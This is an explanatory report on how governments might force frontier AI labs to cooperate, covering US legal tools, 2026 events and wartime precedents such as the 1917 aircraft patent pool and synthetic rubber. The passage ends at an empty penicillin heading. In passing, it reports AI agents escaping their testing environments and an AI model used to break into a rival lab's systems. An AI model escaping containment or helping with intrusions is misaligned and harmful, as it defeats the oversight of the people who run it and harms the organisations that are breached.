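# Forced cooperation among frontier AI developers and its effects on safety

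## What forced cooperation means

Cooperation among frontier AI developers is forced when a state orders competing companies to work together, or gets them to do so by threat or pressure. It can range from a shared record of known dangers to a merger of all the leading companies. Some people who worry about advanced AI favour it because companies that no longer compete would have less reason to hurry. Others oppose it, often because a single project would give a few people a great deal of power.

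Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, stated the idea plainly at an AI conference in Washington while he chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, a post he held until January 2025. He asked whether merging OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google, and perhaps Amazon as well, might serve the country's security. The United States did not have "three Manhattan Projects", he said, "we had one", referring to the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. His argument was about national security, whereas this report is concerned with whether a merger would also make AI less likely to cause a disaster.

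Warner's later proposals would leave the companies separate. His July 2026 legislative package would require safety testing of AI models before public release, according to *Warner unveils AI legislative package* (Belmore, 2026). But the comparison with the atomic bomb has persisted. A congressional commission proposed a Manhattan-style push for superhuman AI in November 2024, and several technology leaders warned against it, as Semafor reported in *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025). Even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has considered the idea. *Sam Altman wonders* (Cassel) quotes him as saying in March 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He also stressed partnership between governments and the companies, which would fall well short of a merger.

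### What a frontier lab has that others want

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Such a model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, the model weights, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question or a buggy program, into an output. The weights start out random. During training, a cluster of computers feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. The cluster repeats this over trillions of words. Later, the model attempts tasks such as coding or mathematics, and the lab's software adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely.

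All this takes many thousands of specialised chips, wired together and running for weeks or months. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, estimates that the biggest US technology companies will spend roughly $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2 percent of the country's economic output. A lab also needs algorithms, the methods that determine how much ability it gets out of a given amount of computing, and staff, who know many things that nobody wrote down, including what the lab tried and abandoned.

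Training a model may cost a lot, but the resulting weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and anyone with a copy and the chips to run it has the model. Algorithms can leak separately, and a thief who has them and enough chips can train new models rather than just run a finished one. In September 2026, security researchers used Anthropic's model Claude to break into OpenAI and reached many of its algorithmic secrets, according to *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

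Several labs are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. AI research is mental work, so the first lab to build AGI could use it to develop better models, and a small lead might grow into a large one. Some of this has already begun. Hashim and colleagues note Anthropic's statement that AI now "leads" more than a quarter of the company's research and development.

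### The leading labs in December 2026

Late in 2025, *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) placed four American companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, ahead on almost all assessments of general capability. A year later, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Anthropic and OpenAI about level. xAI, now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, is behind them. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft also train large models.

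In China the main developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. They publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download, and their best models trail the best American ones by some months. Export rules on chips are meant to preserve that gap. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in July 2026 for tighter controls on chips and on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) because both help China build powerful open-weight models.

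Rankings of this kind are rough because they are based on the models that companies release. Transformer reported in *Government control of AI has begun*, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Anthropic at first gave its model Mythos only to selected organisations, and that the White House then asked the company not to widen access. Still, other things being equal, a gap of months means that the American labs, pooled or separate, could stop advancing for about that long before a Chinese lab caught up.

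### Why a lab might cut safety to stay ahead

Suppose a lab is two months ahead of its nearest rival and wants four months to test a new model for dangerous behaviour. If it waits, the rival releases first and takes the customers, and perhaps reaches AGI first too. Only the lab loses by waiting, but everyone is exposed to the danger that testing would have removed. The rival faces the same choice, so both may skip tests that either would have run without competition. Racing, in this sense, means cutting safety effort to develop AI before a rival. It can happen without bad intent if each company expects the other to press on.

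Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that developers who feared unrestrained corporate AI founded first OpenAI and then Anthropic, and that market incentives turned each into the kind of corporation its founders had distrusted. People inside the labs also describe this pressure. Axios reported that more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed a petition to Washington in July 2026, titled "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, with Altman's support.

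This testimony does not measure how much safety work the labs have dropped, and it comes from interested parties. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, found many people deeply suspicious of the companies' motives. Competition can also help safety as well as harm it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on the case for a merger, describes how rivals can scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products where customers want them and can tell the difference.

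Governments are also racing to develop AI. When the labs called for a slowdown, President Trump replied, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that believes this might well merge its country's labs, but it would do so to develop AI faster.

### Two scales: compulsion and pooling

Most public argument about state control of AI relies on the word "nationalisation", but The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* points out that the term can obscure as much as it clarifies. Two measures are more useful. One is how much pressure the state applies.

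| Degree of compulsion | What the state does | What a lab risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Free agreement | Permits the cooperation, or stays out of it | Nothing from the state |
| Agreement under threat | Asks, and lets it be known that refusal has a price | Lost contracts, blacklisting, a later order |
| Ordered conduct | Commands specific joint acts, such as warning rivals of a dangerous flaw | Legal penalties |
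| Ordered merger | Combines the labs in one organisation | Its separate existence, whether it refuses or not |
| State ownership | Takes the labs over | Replacement of its managers by the new owner |

Forced cooperation begins at the second row. It also requires labs to work with each other. Warner's bill on safety testing would compel every lab, but each could comply alone. Government ownership does not guarantee cooperation either, since a government could buy two labs and leave them to compete.

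The other measure is what the labs pool. They give up the least by sharing safety findings. A lab loses little by telling its rivals about a trick that makes models ignore their safeguards, though some findings do reveal how the lab built its model. Computing power is worth far more, but a lab can lend chips and take them back. It cannot take back algorithms once a rival's engineers have learned them, and sharing model weights gives rivals the finished product. Staff who move into a common team bring their knowledge with them, including what was never written down.

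Authority over training and release is hard to place in this order. Labs could keep their chips, weights and staff and still submit to a common board that decides when each lab may start a training run or release a model. They would give up much of their independence without pooling any knowledge.

Plans with the same label can involve very different degrees of pooling. In 2023 the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published a call for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety", the same comparison that Warner used. One of the project's core functions was to bring the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together to disclose their plans in confidence and develop shared safety protocols, which is near the light end of pooling. Warner's version, an ordered merger of four or five companies, would pool everything from safety findings to release decisions.

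Actual cooperation among the labs has so far been much looser. Microsoft, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a trade organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023 (Confino, 2023, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*). In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks to "prioritize safety", as its policy chief, Chris Lehane, put it. Both arrangements are voluntary, so neither is forced cooperation. The September work ranks low on the second scale because the companies announced joint safety work but no sharing of chips or weights.

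Yet Yildirim notes that Amodei had asked in his essay for the US government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation. Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, an antitrust lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) of coordinating to slow AI development at the possible expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Antitrust law forbids agreements that suppress competition, so a company that already wants to cooperate may welcome a government order to do so. Such an order therefore doesn't prove that the company was reluctant.

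The opposite case, in which labs "volunteer" under threat, is harder to classify. Early in 2026 the Defense Department demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models. According to Cassel, officials suggested that they might impose the government's terms by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In a statement from his office, *Warner Raises Alarm Over Defense Dept Pressure on Anthropic* (2026), Sen. Mark Warner, by then vice chairman of his committee, objected to reports that the department was trying to "bully" a leading company. The administration later designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a step that Warner's office called unprecedented in *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies' Engagements* (2026).

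By August the White House had a framework, under Executive Order 14409, for reviewing frontier models before their release. The framework is voluntary, though *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, summarises a letter in which he and four other senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards. On paper, labs choose whether to submit a model for review, but their managers make that choice knowing what happened to Anthropic.

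A government review of a model is not forced cooperation by itself, because the lab shares nothing with its competitors. If officials also asked the labs, just as politely, to share the review findings with one another, the sensible test would be what a lab expected to happen if it declined. If it expected punishment, it would be agreeing under threat, whatever the document called the arrangement. Outsiders often won't be able to tell, because a lab may have its own reasons to share and will rarely say that it acted out of fear. Forced cooperation will probably be of lower quality, since a company that shares only to avoid a penalty has an incentive to share as little as officials will accept.

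### What decides whether pooling makes AI safer

People usually propose merging AI developers to reduce racing. A single project would have no domestic rival, but teams inside it could still compete, and a foreign government might respond by speeding up its own labs. Forethought concluded that a merger would probably reduce racing among Western companies, but could not tell whether it would increase or reduce racing between the United States and China.

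The effect on safety also depends on what knowledge the labs share. A method for testing a model's honesty is useful to all of them, but researchers who share such methods may also share techniques for building more capable models, which would speed up every lab. A single project would have fewer places to guard and could draw on the state's defences, but it would also hold more worth stealing and attract more determined thieves.

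A merger would also leave fewer people in control of AI, unless its designers placed effective checks on the project. Fortune (2026) described the quarrel between Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon as a sign of how few corporate leaders and officials already decide how these systems are built and used. It noted that in 2023 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called control of the field by a few companies the "number two problem". A merger would change who catches errors as well. Competing labs have the expertise to spot faults in each other's models and a motive to point them out. In a single project, the people best able to find a fault would work for the organisation that made it.

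## How a government can push labs together

No American statute requires competing AI companies to work together. A president who wanted them to would have to rely on laws that Congress wrote with other industries in mind, such as steel and munitions. In 2026 officials used or threatened to use several of these laws, mostly against technology companies, which gives some idea of what each one allows.

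### Priority orders

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed soon after the Korean War began, gives the president the most direct power over private companies. Title I lets him require a company to accept a federal contract and fill it ahead of other work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), he must consider the order necessary or appropriate for national defence. He must also find that the material is scarce and essential, and that the government cannot otherwise get it without seriously disrupting civilian buyers. Wilful disobedience carries a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

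Priority orders would work for computing power much as they do for steel. The Defense Department could place one with a cloud company, which would then have to serve a government AI project before its commercial customers. Knowledge is harder to obtain this way, because the Defense Production Act covers technical information only where it is ancillary to the use of goods, and a lab would argue that its best model's weights don't qualify. A priority order also applies only between a buyer and a seller, so it might make OpenAI serve the government first, but it would not make OpenAI share its code with Anthropic. Officials could try to avoid this limit by ordering everything a joint project needs from each lab. That would mean using a law about supplying goods to make labs surrender trade secrets, and the labs would very likely sue.

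The Act also lets the government demand information. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order that required developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government, but not to other labs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Earlier presidents used the Act for much more than weapons, and Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that it has become a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". A pending House bill would limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but the Congressional Research Service reported that no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August. The limit might be weaker than it appears, since the president declares national emergencies.

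Most of the Act expires on 11 December 2026. Congress moved the date from 30 September in a stopgap funding bill (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). If Congress doesn't extend the Act again, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts after that date, though they can arguably keep placing orders under contracts that already have priority, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Congress has usually acted in time. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorisations since 1950 and at least two lapses in the last 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025.

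### Voluntary agreements

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that a few sections of the Act never expire. One of them lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or to preparation for it. Officials then work out an agreement with the companies, in meetings that a government representative chairs and records. The attorney general must certify that an arrangement that restricts competition less would not be enough. A participant later sued under antitrust law can use the agreement as a defence, but only for acts that the agreement covers.

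Trump used this power under the Defense Production Act for munitions makers in June 2026. His memorandum found that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's head of industrial policy, said the aim was to let suppliers work on shared bottlenecks together and "essentially collude". Cadenazzi had been pushing for the arrangement for nine months, according to Roque (2026) in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*.

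The same procedure could cover AI labs. The required finding is loose enough that a president could plausibly base it on a threat such as AI-assisted attacks on power grids. The labs could then exchange test results or warnings with legal protection. But the agreement permits cooperation and doesn't require it, so the state would need some other way to get a reluctant lab to take part.

### Contracts and licences as threats

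The Pentagon tried one such method in February, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Hegseth wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act and to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company's technology as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it.

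Anthropic still refused, and the department did not invoke the Act. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department made the supply chain designation, which restricts the products' use in defence contracts. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. Anthropic sued. In early rulings, a federal judge in California suspended the main measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington let a related designation stand in April.

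The episode shows that a lab with enough commercial customers can survive the loss of government business. It also exposed a weakness in using procurement threats to bring labs together. Hegseth could cut off one supplier because its rivals were ready to take over. If the labs refused jointly, or if the government had already merged them, the government would have no other supplier.

Export controls are a more serious threat. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends a technology abroad, and it can impose the requirement on a single company by letter. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. Since the labs employ many foreign researchers, a rule on training methods could keep those researchers from their work. Courts have little power to review such decisions. A January 2025 rule would have required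 licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May.

In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. He meant cooperation with officials, but the government could use the same threat to make labs cooperate with each other. Export controls cannot by themselves require labs to share. They may even hinder sharing, because a lab would need licences before showing controlled methods to a rival's foreign staff.

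Michael is also one of four officials Trump named to lead his Super Intelligence Force, a body meant to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and others. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, points out that it has no statutory authority, no budget and no place in government. It therefore cannot order a lab to do anything, though its leaders can to some extent through their other jobs. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust and consumer law, and had opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. When these two labs discuss cooperation with the Force, they are dealing with an official who could penalise them over a separate matter.

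In November, The Washington Post reported that Hegseth and his deputy had weighed invoking the Defense Production Act to make the chipmaker Nvidia reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Act gives the president no power over a private company's personnel, but an administration official said it could force Nvidia to shift production to less profitable military work, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*. A Pentagon official denied that the secretary or his deputies had proposed this. If the report is right, officials saw the Act as a way to make a company do something the Act could not require. They could press labs to join a common project in the same way.

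### Shares and seizure

A government could also gain influence by becoming a shareholder. In June 2026 Trump confirmed that officials were considering public stakes in AI companies, and said "the American public essentially becomes a partner". *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) describes one version in which OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that pays dividends to households. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a 50 percent stake in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that same week, and Trump said the two of them were not "that far apart" on economics.

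These proposals were mostly about sharing profits. A small stake would give the state a vote and perhaps a seat on the board, but not control. If the state owned half of every lab, it could press for joint work from inside each company. Even then, other shareholders could sue directors who gave valuable secrets to a rival for nothing.

The most drastic option is to seize the labs and pay for them. President Truman tried something close to this in April 1952, when a strike threatened steel production during the Korean War. He ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. In 1947, Congress had declined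 to give presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes.

Truman had two statutes that let him take private property under certain conditions, although his lawyers conceded that he had not met them. One was Title II of the Defense Production Act, which covered the requisition of property. Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, so a president who seized AI labs today would have less statutory support than Truman had. The other, a section of the Selective Service Act, is still in force. It lets the president take over a plant that refuses a military order for articles or materials. That might cover a data centre, but it fits a research company poorly.

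A new statute could authorize the government to take over the labs, but Congress would also have to fund the purchase. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, which normally means market value. Early in 2026, private investors valued OpenAI at about $850 billion and Anthropic at $380 billion, and Anthropic's value has climbed steeply since. Google DeepMind has no separate valuation because it belongs to Alphabet. By comparison, the Congressional Research Service notes that the Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for all activities under the Defense Production Act in fiscal 2027. That is about a fortieth of the two labs' combined early-2026 value. The labs' researchers could also resign immediately after the purchase.

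### How antitrust law gets in the way

Labs that cooperate without a government order risk violating antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds outright, such as price-fixing and plain agreements to limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

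*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists forms of cooperation that range from testing each other's models and reporting incidents to pooling computing power and pausing development together. The antitrust risk varies greatly. Warning each other of a dangerous flaw takes nothing from the labs' customers, but agreeing to a pause withholds better products from them, as a cartel might, even if the purpose is to prevent a disaster. A safety motive is a weak defence because the law does not let companies decide that competition itself is harmful. For that reason, the US Supreme Court in 1978 rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings.

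The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some antitrust relief for joint research. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying ventures, and a venture that notifies the authorities in time faces single damages instead of triple. Two labs could use it to build a common safety test. The act was not designed for agreements about when to release products, and even a qualifying venture can still be sued.

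*Buist v. Anthropic*, a suit over the labs' talks on slowing AI, shows the antitrust risk of such cooperation. Four consumers filed it in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, seeking triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and contains no leaked documents. Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day the company confirmed that joint work was already under way. The plaintiffs present this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the risk and went ahead.

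The plaintiffs stress that Congress has enacted no antitrust exemption and that no agency compelled the companies' conduct. If the government had ordered it under a valid law, the case would be very different. The plaintiffs do not claim in their complaint that the safety concerns are fake. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

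The labs have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, as reported in Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" means that the leading companies want protection from newer competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". The worry is reasonable, since a company that is ahead has the most to gain if everyone agrees to slow down.

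Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter useful cooperation, even if the case would fail. He notes that Anthropic asked regulators for guidance as early as 2024. He would keep competition law but add safe harbours modelled on existing rules for shared research and information. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan.

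Such a letter would help with joint testing, where the main obstacle is uncertainty. It would not have stopped *Buist*, because it does not bind private plaintiffs. A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against private suits and has government officials attend their meetings. The administration has already approved this arrangement for munitions makers, but it accuses the labs of trying to keep out competitors. It can justify treating the labs differently by arguing that munitions makers would cooperate to produce more, whereas the labs want to slow down.

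### Soft nationalisation

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued in 2024 that the United States was unlikely to take over its labs outright. They expected soft nationalisation, in which state control grows through many separate measures without a change of ownership. Officials might screen staff, restrict exports and later demand a say in releases, each in response to a particular security concern.

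Much of what happened in 2026 fits this description, including the supply chain designation and the talk of public stakes. But officials can also give up control, as they did when they dropped Biden's reporting rule and the licence requirement for model weights. The 2026 measures were also inconsistent. One part of the government wanted fewer limits on Anthropic's models while another investigated the company over escaped agents.

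Critics of state intervention such as Grabow accept that presidential power is growing but object to that growth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, criticised the idea of gradual control from the opposite position. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought private companies could not protect such a technology or manage its dangers.

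Soft nationalisation would not necessarily lead to pooling, because most of its tools connect the government to one lab at a time. But officials who collected secrets from all the labs would know more than any single lab, and could use that knowledge to build a joint project.

### What the Chinese state can do

The Chinese government faces fewer legal obstacles to making labs cooperate. A 2017 law requires companies and citizens to support state intelligence work, and the courts answer to the Communist Party, which also has committees inside large private companies. Developers must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many generative AI services to the public. The state can also gain influence over a company by buying a small stake. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats.

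Beijing also punishes companies that displease it. Regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, in November 2020, and fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) five months later. The government has forced companies to merge as well, including its two main train makers in 2015, though it already owned both. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are private companies and still compete. The state could probably make them share a great deal, though doing so would probably weaken the rivalry that has helped them catch up.

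### What existing law can compel

An American president has much less room. How far he could go without Congress depends on what he wants the labs to pool.

| What the labs would pool | What existing law offers | What would need a new statute |
|---|---|---|
| Safety findings | Compulsory reports to the government; legal cover for willing labs to share | A duty to inform rivals |
| Computing power | Priority orders, while the Act is in force | A permanent claim on the labs' own clusters |
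| Algorithms and model weights | A doubtful claim under priority orders | A clear power to take them, with payment |
| Staff | A reserve of executives who volunteer for government service | Any power to assign employees |
| Authority over training and release | Export licences; informal pressure | A licensing system for models |
| Whole companies | Mergers that boards and shareholders accept | An ordered merger or seizure, with payment |

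Whether the government can make labs share safety findings is less clear-cut than the table suggests. It can compel each lab to report its findings, but passing the reports to competitors is harder because the reports may contain trade secrets. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government might have to pay a lab whose secrets it disclosed. A statute could reduce this problem by requiring labs to share only a narrow class of facts, such as new ways to defeat safeguards, and not how they built their models.

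A president who did not want to wait for Congress would probably combine a voluntary agreement with pressure. He could offer the labs protection from suits like *Buist* and let them know that those who stayed out might be refused export licences or investigated. This could plausibly produce shared testing and some shared computing power. It would be a weak basis for a merger, since the labs could challenge the threats in court, as Anthropic did, or wait for the next administration.

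## Pooling in wartime

American officials have combined legal protection and pressure before. In 1917 they got competing aircraft makers to share their patents, and during the Second World War they organised joint work on synthetic rubber and penicillin. The Manhattan Project, which supporters of an AI merger mention most often, also depended on private companies but required them to share much less with each other.

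### The aircraft patent pool of 1917

By 1917 American aircraft makers had been fighting over patents for eight years. The Wright brothers had patented a way of keeping a plane level by twisting its wings, and they claimed that the patent also covered the hinged wing flaps that their rival Glenn Curtiss used. They sued him in 1909. Curtiss lost in 1914, but he made a small change to his controls and the litigation had to begin again. *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* (Bittlingmayer, 1988) reports that the Wright-Martin Company, which had taken over the patent, then demanded $1,000 for each plane that other firms built. Some manufacturers hesitated to accept military contracts because they feared a lawsuit.

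The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a federal research body, proposed that the companies license their patents to one another. Wright-Martin wanted a royalty of 5 percent, and the government offered 1.25 percent. According to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, officials promised large orders to firms that joined and threatened to take the patents for public use. Congress passed legislation for this purpose. Wright-Martin and Curtiss agreed in June and immediately received contracts worth millions of dollars.

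The pool covered patents on aircraft structures but not on engines or instruments. It began with about 130 patents and soon had nearly 200, according to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*. Members paid $200 for each plane they built, of which Wright-Martin received $135 and Curtiss $40, up to $2 million each. They could use all the other patents free, including future ones. The exception was any invention that a board of three arbitrators judged important or expensive enough to earn a royalty. A company could leave the pool, but the patents it had contributed stayed in.

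The companies ran the association, but the government was almost their only customer and decided what they built. It chose a British plane, the DH-4, partly because Britain charged nothing for the licence, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The U.S. Aircraft Industry During World War I*. Some American designers complained that officials had ignored promising American planes.

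American output rose from 411 planes in 1916 to 14,020 in 1918, according to AIA's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1953* (1953), an industry yearbook. This was still a disappointment. The government had aimed for 22,625 planes and Congress had provided $640 million, yet the country had to buy most of its combat aircraft from Britain and France, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *WWI Production*. No American-designed plane fought at the front. Factories delivered 4,846 DH-4s by the end of the war, but the early ones were poorly built, according to the museum's *De Havilland DH-4*. The main technical success was the Liberty engine, which two engineers from different companies designed in five days. Car makers had built 17,935 of them by the end of 1918. This success can't be credited to the pool, which excluded engines.

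The patents may not have been holding up production. In *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, Katznelson and Howells (2015) argue that officials invented the problem so that the government, the main buyer, could get the technology cheaply. Their summary, Oxford University Press' *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (2014), points out that the Wright side never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing after winning in court. The historian Tom Crouch, quoted in *After the Wright Brothers Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market* (2015), also found little solid evidence that the suits had seriously harmed American aviation. The suits clearly made some firms nervous, but most of the growth in output probably came from government orders.

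Orders stopped when the war ended, and production fell to 328 planes in 1920. The pool lasted longer. Newspapers attacked it as an "aircraft trust" within weeks of its creation, and officials got the royalties halved in response. Investigators cleared it repeatedly. In 1972 the Justice Department sued, alleging that the agreement had reduced competition in research. One government lawyer described the pool as "a sort of insurance arrangement against being out innovated by others". The companies gave it up in 1975, 58 years after the emergency that produced it.

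Bittlingmayer doubts that the aircraft patent pool did much damage. Aircraft makers kept competing fiercely, and Douglas's share of American airline fleets fell from 93 percent in 1944 to 27 percent in 1965. Aerospace patents that members put into the pool between 1968 and 1972 were only about 8 percent of all new aerospace patents. Katznelson and Howells suspect that the pool depressed innovation in its first decade, when patenting declined, but they offer this as a hypothesis, and the collapse of military orders could explain much of the decline. The pool's arbitrators also rewarded some inventors, granting payment for 51 of the 159 patents that came before them from 1929 to 1935 and no payment for 87.

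### Synthetic rubber

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 and its advance through Asia cut the United States off from about nine-tenths of the world's natural rubber. Standard Oil of New Jersey controlled the American rights to a substitute, Buna S, a synthetic rubber suitable for tyres. I.G. Farben, a German chemical cartel, had developed it after agreeing in the late 1920s to share research with Standard. When war began in Europe in 1939, the partners divided their joint patents, and Standard kept the rights for the United States (Solo, 1959, *Synthetic Rubber*).

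Standard first tried to organise the industry through a joint company with the tyre makers, in which it would hold 51 percent of the common stock. Instead, in 1941, Standard, Goodyear, Goodrich, Firestone and U.S. Rubber made an information-sharing agreement with the Rubber Reserve Company, a government corporation. The firms had good reason to want the state involved. According to Streb, in *Can Politicians Speed Up Long-Term Technological Change?*, natural rubber was so cheap in peacetime that firms needed price and sales guarantees before they would make Buna S. Standard also faced an antitrust case over its German agreements, which it settled in March 1942 by licensing its rubber patents for free for the rest of the war.

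The rubber companies gave up more than the aircraft makers had. Patents are public, so the 1917 pool let its members use inventions they could already read about. The rubber agreement also covered trade secrets, and the teaching site PSLC describes it as the first time so many American companies had agreed to share theirs. Eleven university groups joined the research. The Rubber Reserve Company controlled raw materials and production, while the rubber companies ran plants the government had paid for and owned.

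The United States made a few hundred tons of general-purpose synthetic rubber in 1941 and roughly 700,000 tons in 1945. Shared information helped the companies quickly build many plants that used much the same recipe. Public money and guaranteed purchases probably mattered at least as much, since without them no company would have built on that scale.

The government continued the cooperative research after the war and sold the plants to private companies in the mid-1950s. By then the programme had attracted serious criticism. Morris (2017), in a history first published in 1989, judges the research effort of 1942 to 1956 a failure overall and concludes that vigorous competition stimulates innovation better. He thinks such programmes can improve existing products but are poor at creating new ones. His explanation, quoted in *Government in science synthetic rubber* (2012), is that a company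 gained nothing from a breakthrough it would have to share with competitors, and might lose by it. The universities chose topics that suited their own interests and used the programme to fund their graduate students.

Besides compulsory sharing, two other conditions could have weakened the American firms' incentive to innovate. The firms worked under cost-plus contracts, in which the government reimbursed their spending and added a fee, so they had little reason to economise. Streb found that I.G. Farben, which sold at fixed prices, improved its efficiency more. The American firms also didn't own the plants that their inventions would have improved.

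Patent records are also inconclusive. *War Mobilization and its Impact on Patenting in the United States* (Field, 2019) found that patenting fell significantly in rubber and plastics between 1941 and 1948, but also in chemicals, petroleum and instruments, which suggests that the war disrupted research generally. Patenting in aviation held steady even though the 1917 pool was still in force, but the aircraft makers shared only part of their technology and could still earn royalties on major inventions.

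Morris's argument is most convincing for the years after 1945. During the war the companies had an urgent common task and a buyer for everything they made. Afterwards they were asked to help firms they expected to compete with. A compulsory AI pool could have the same problem if it outlasted the emergency that justified it. It might then be better at refining known safety tests than at finding new ways to make models safe.

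### Penicillin

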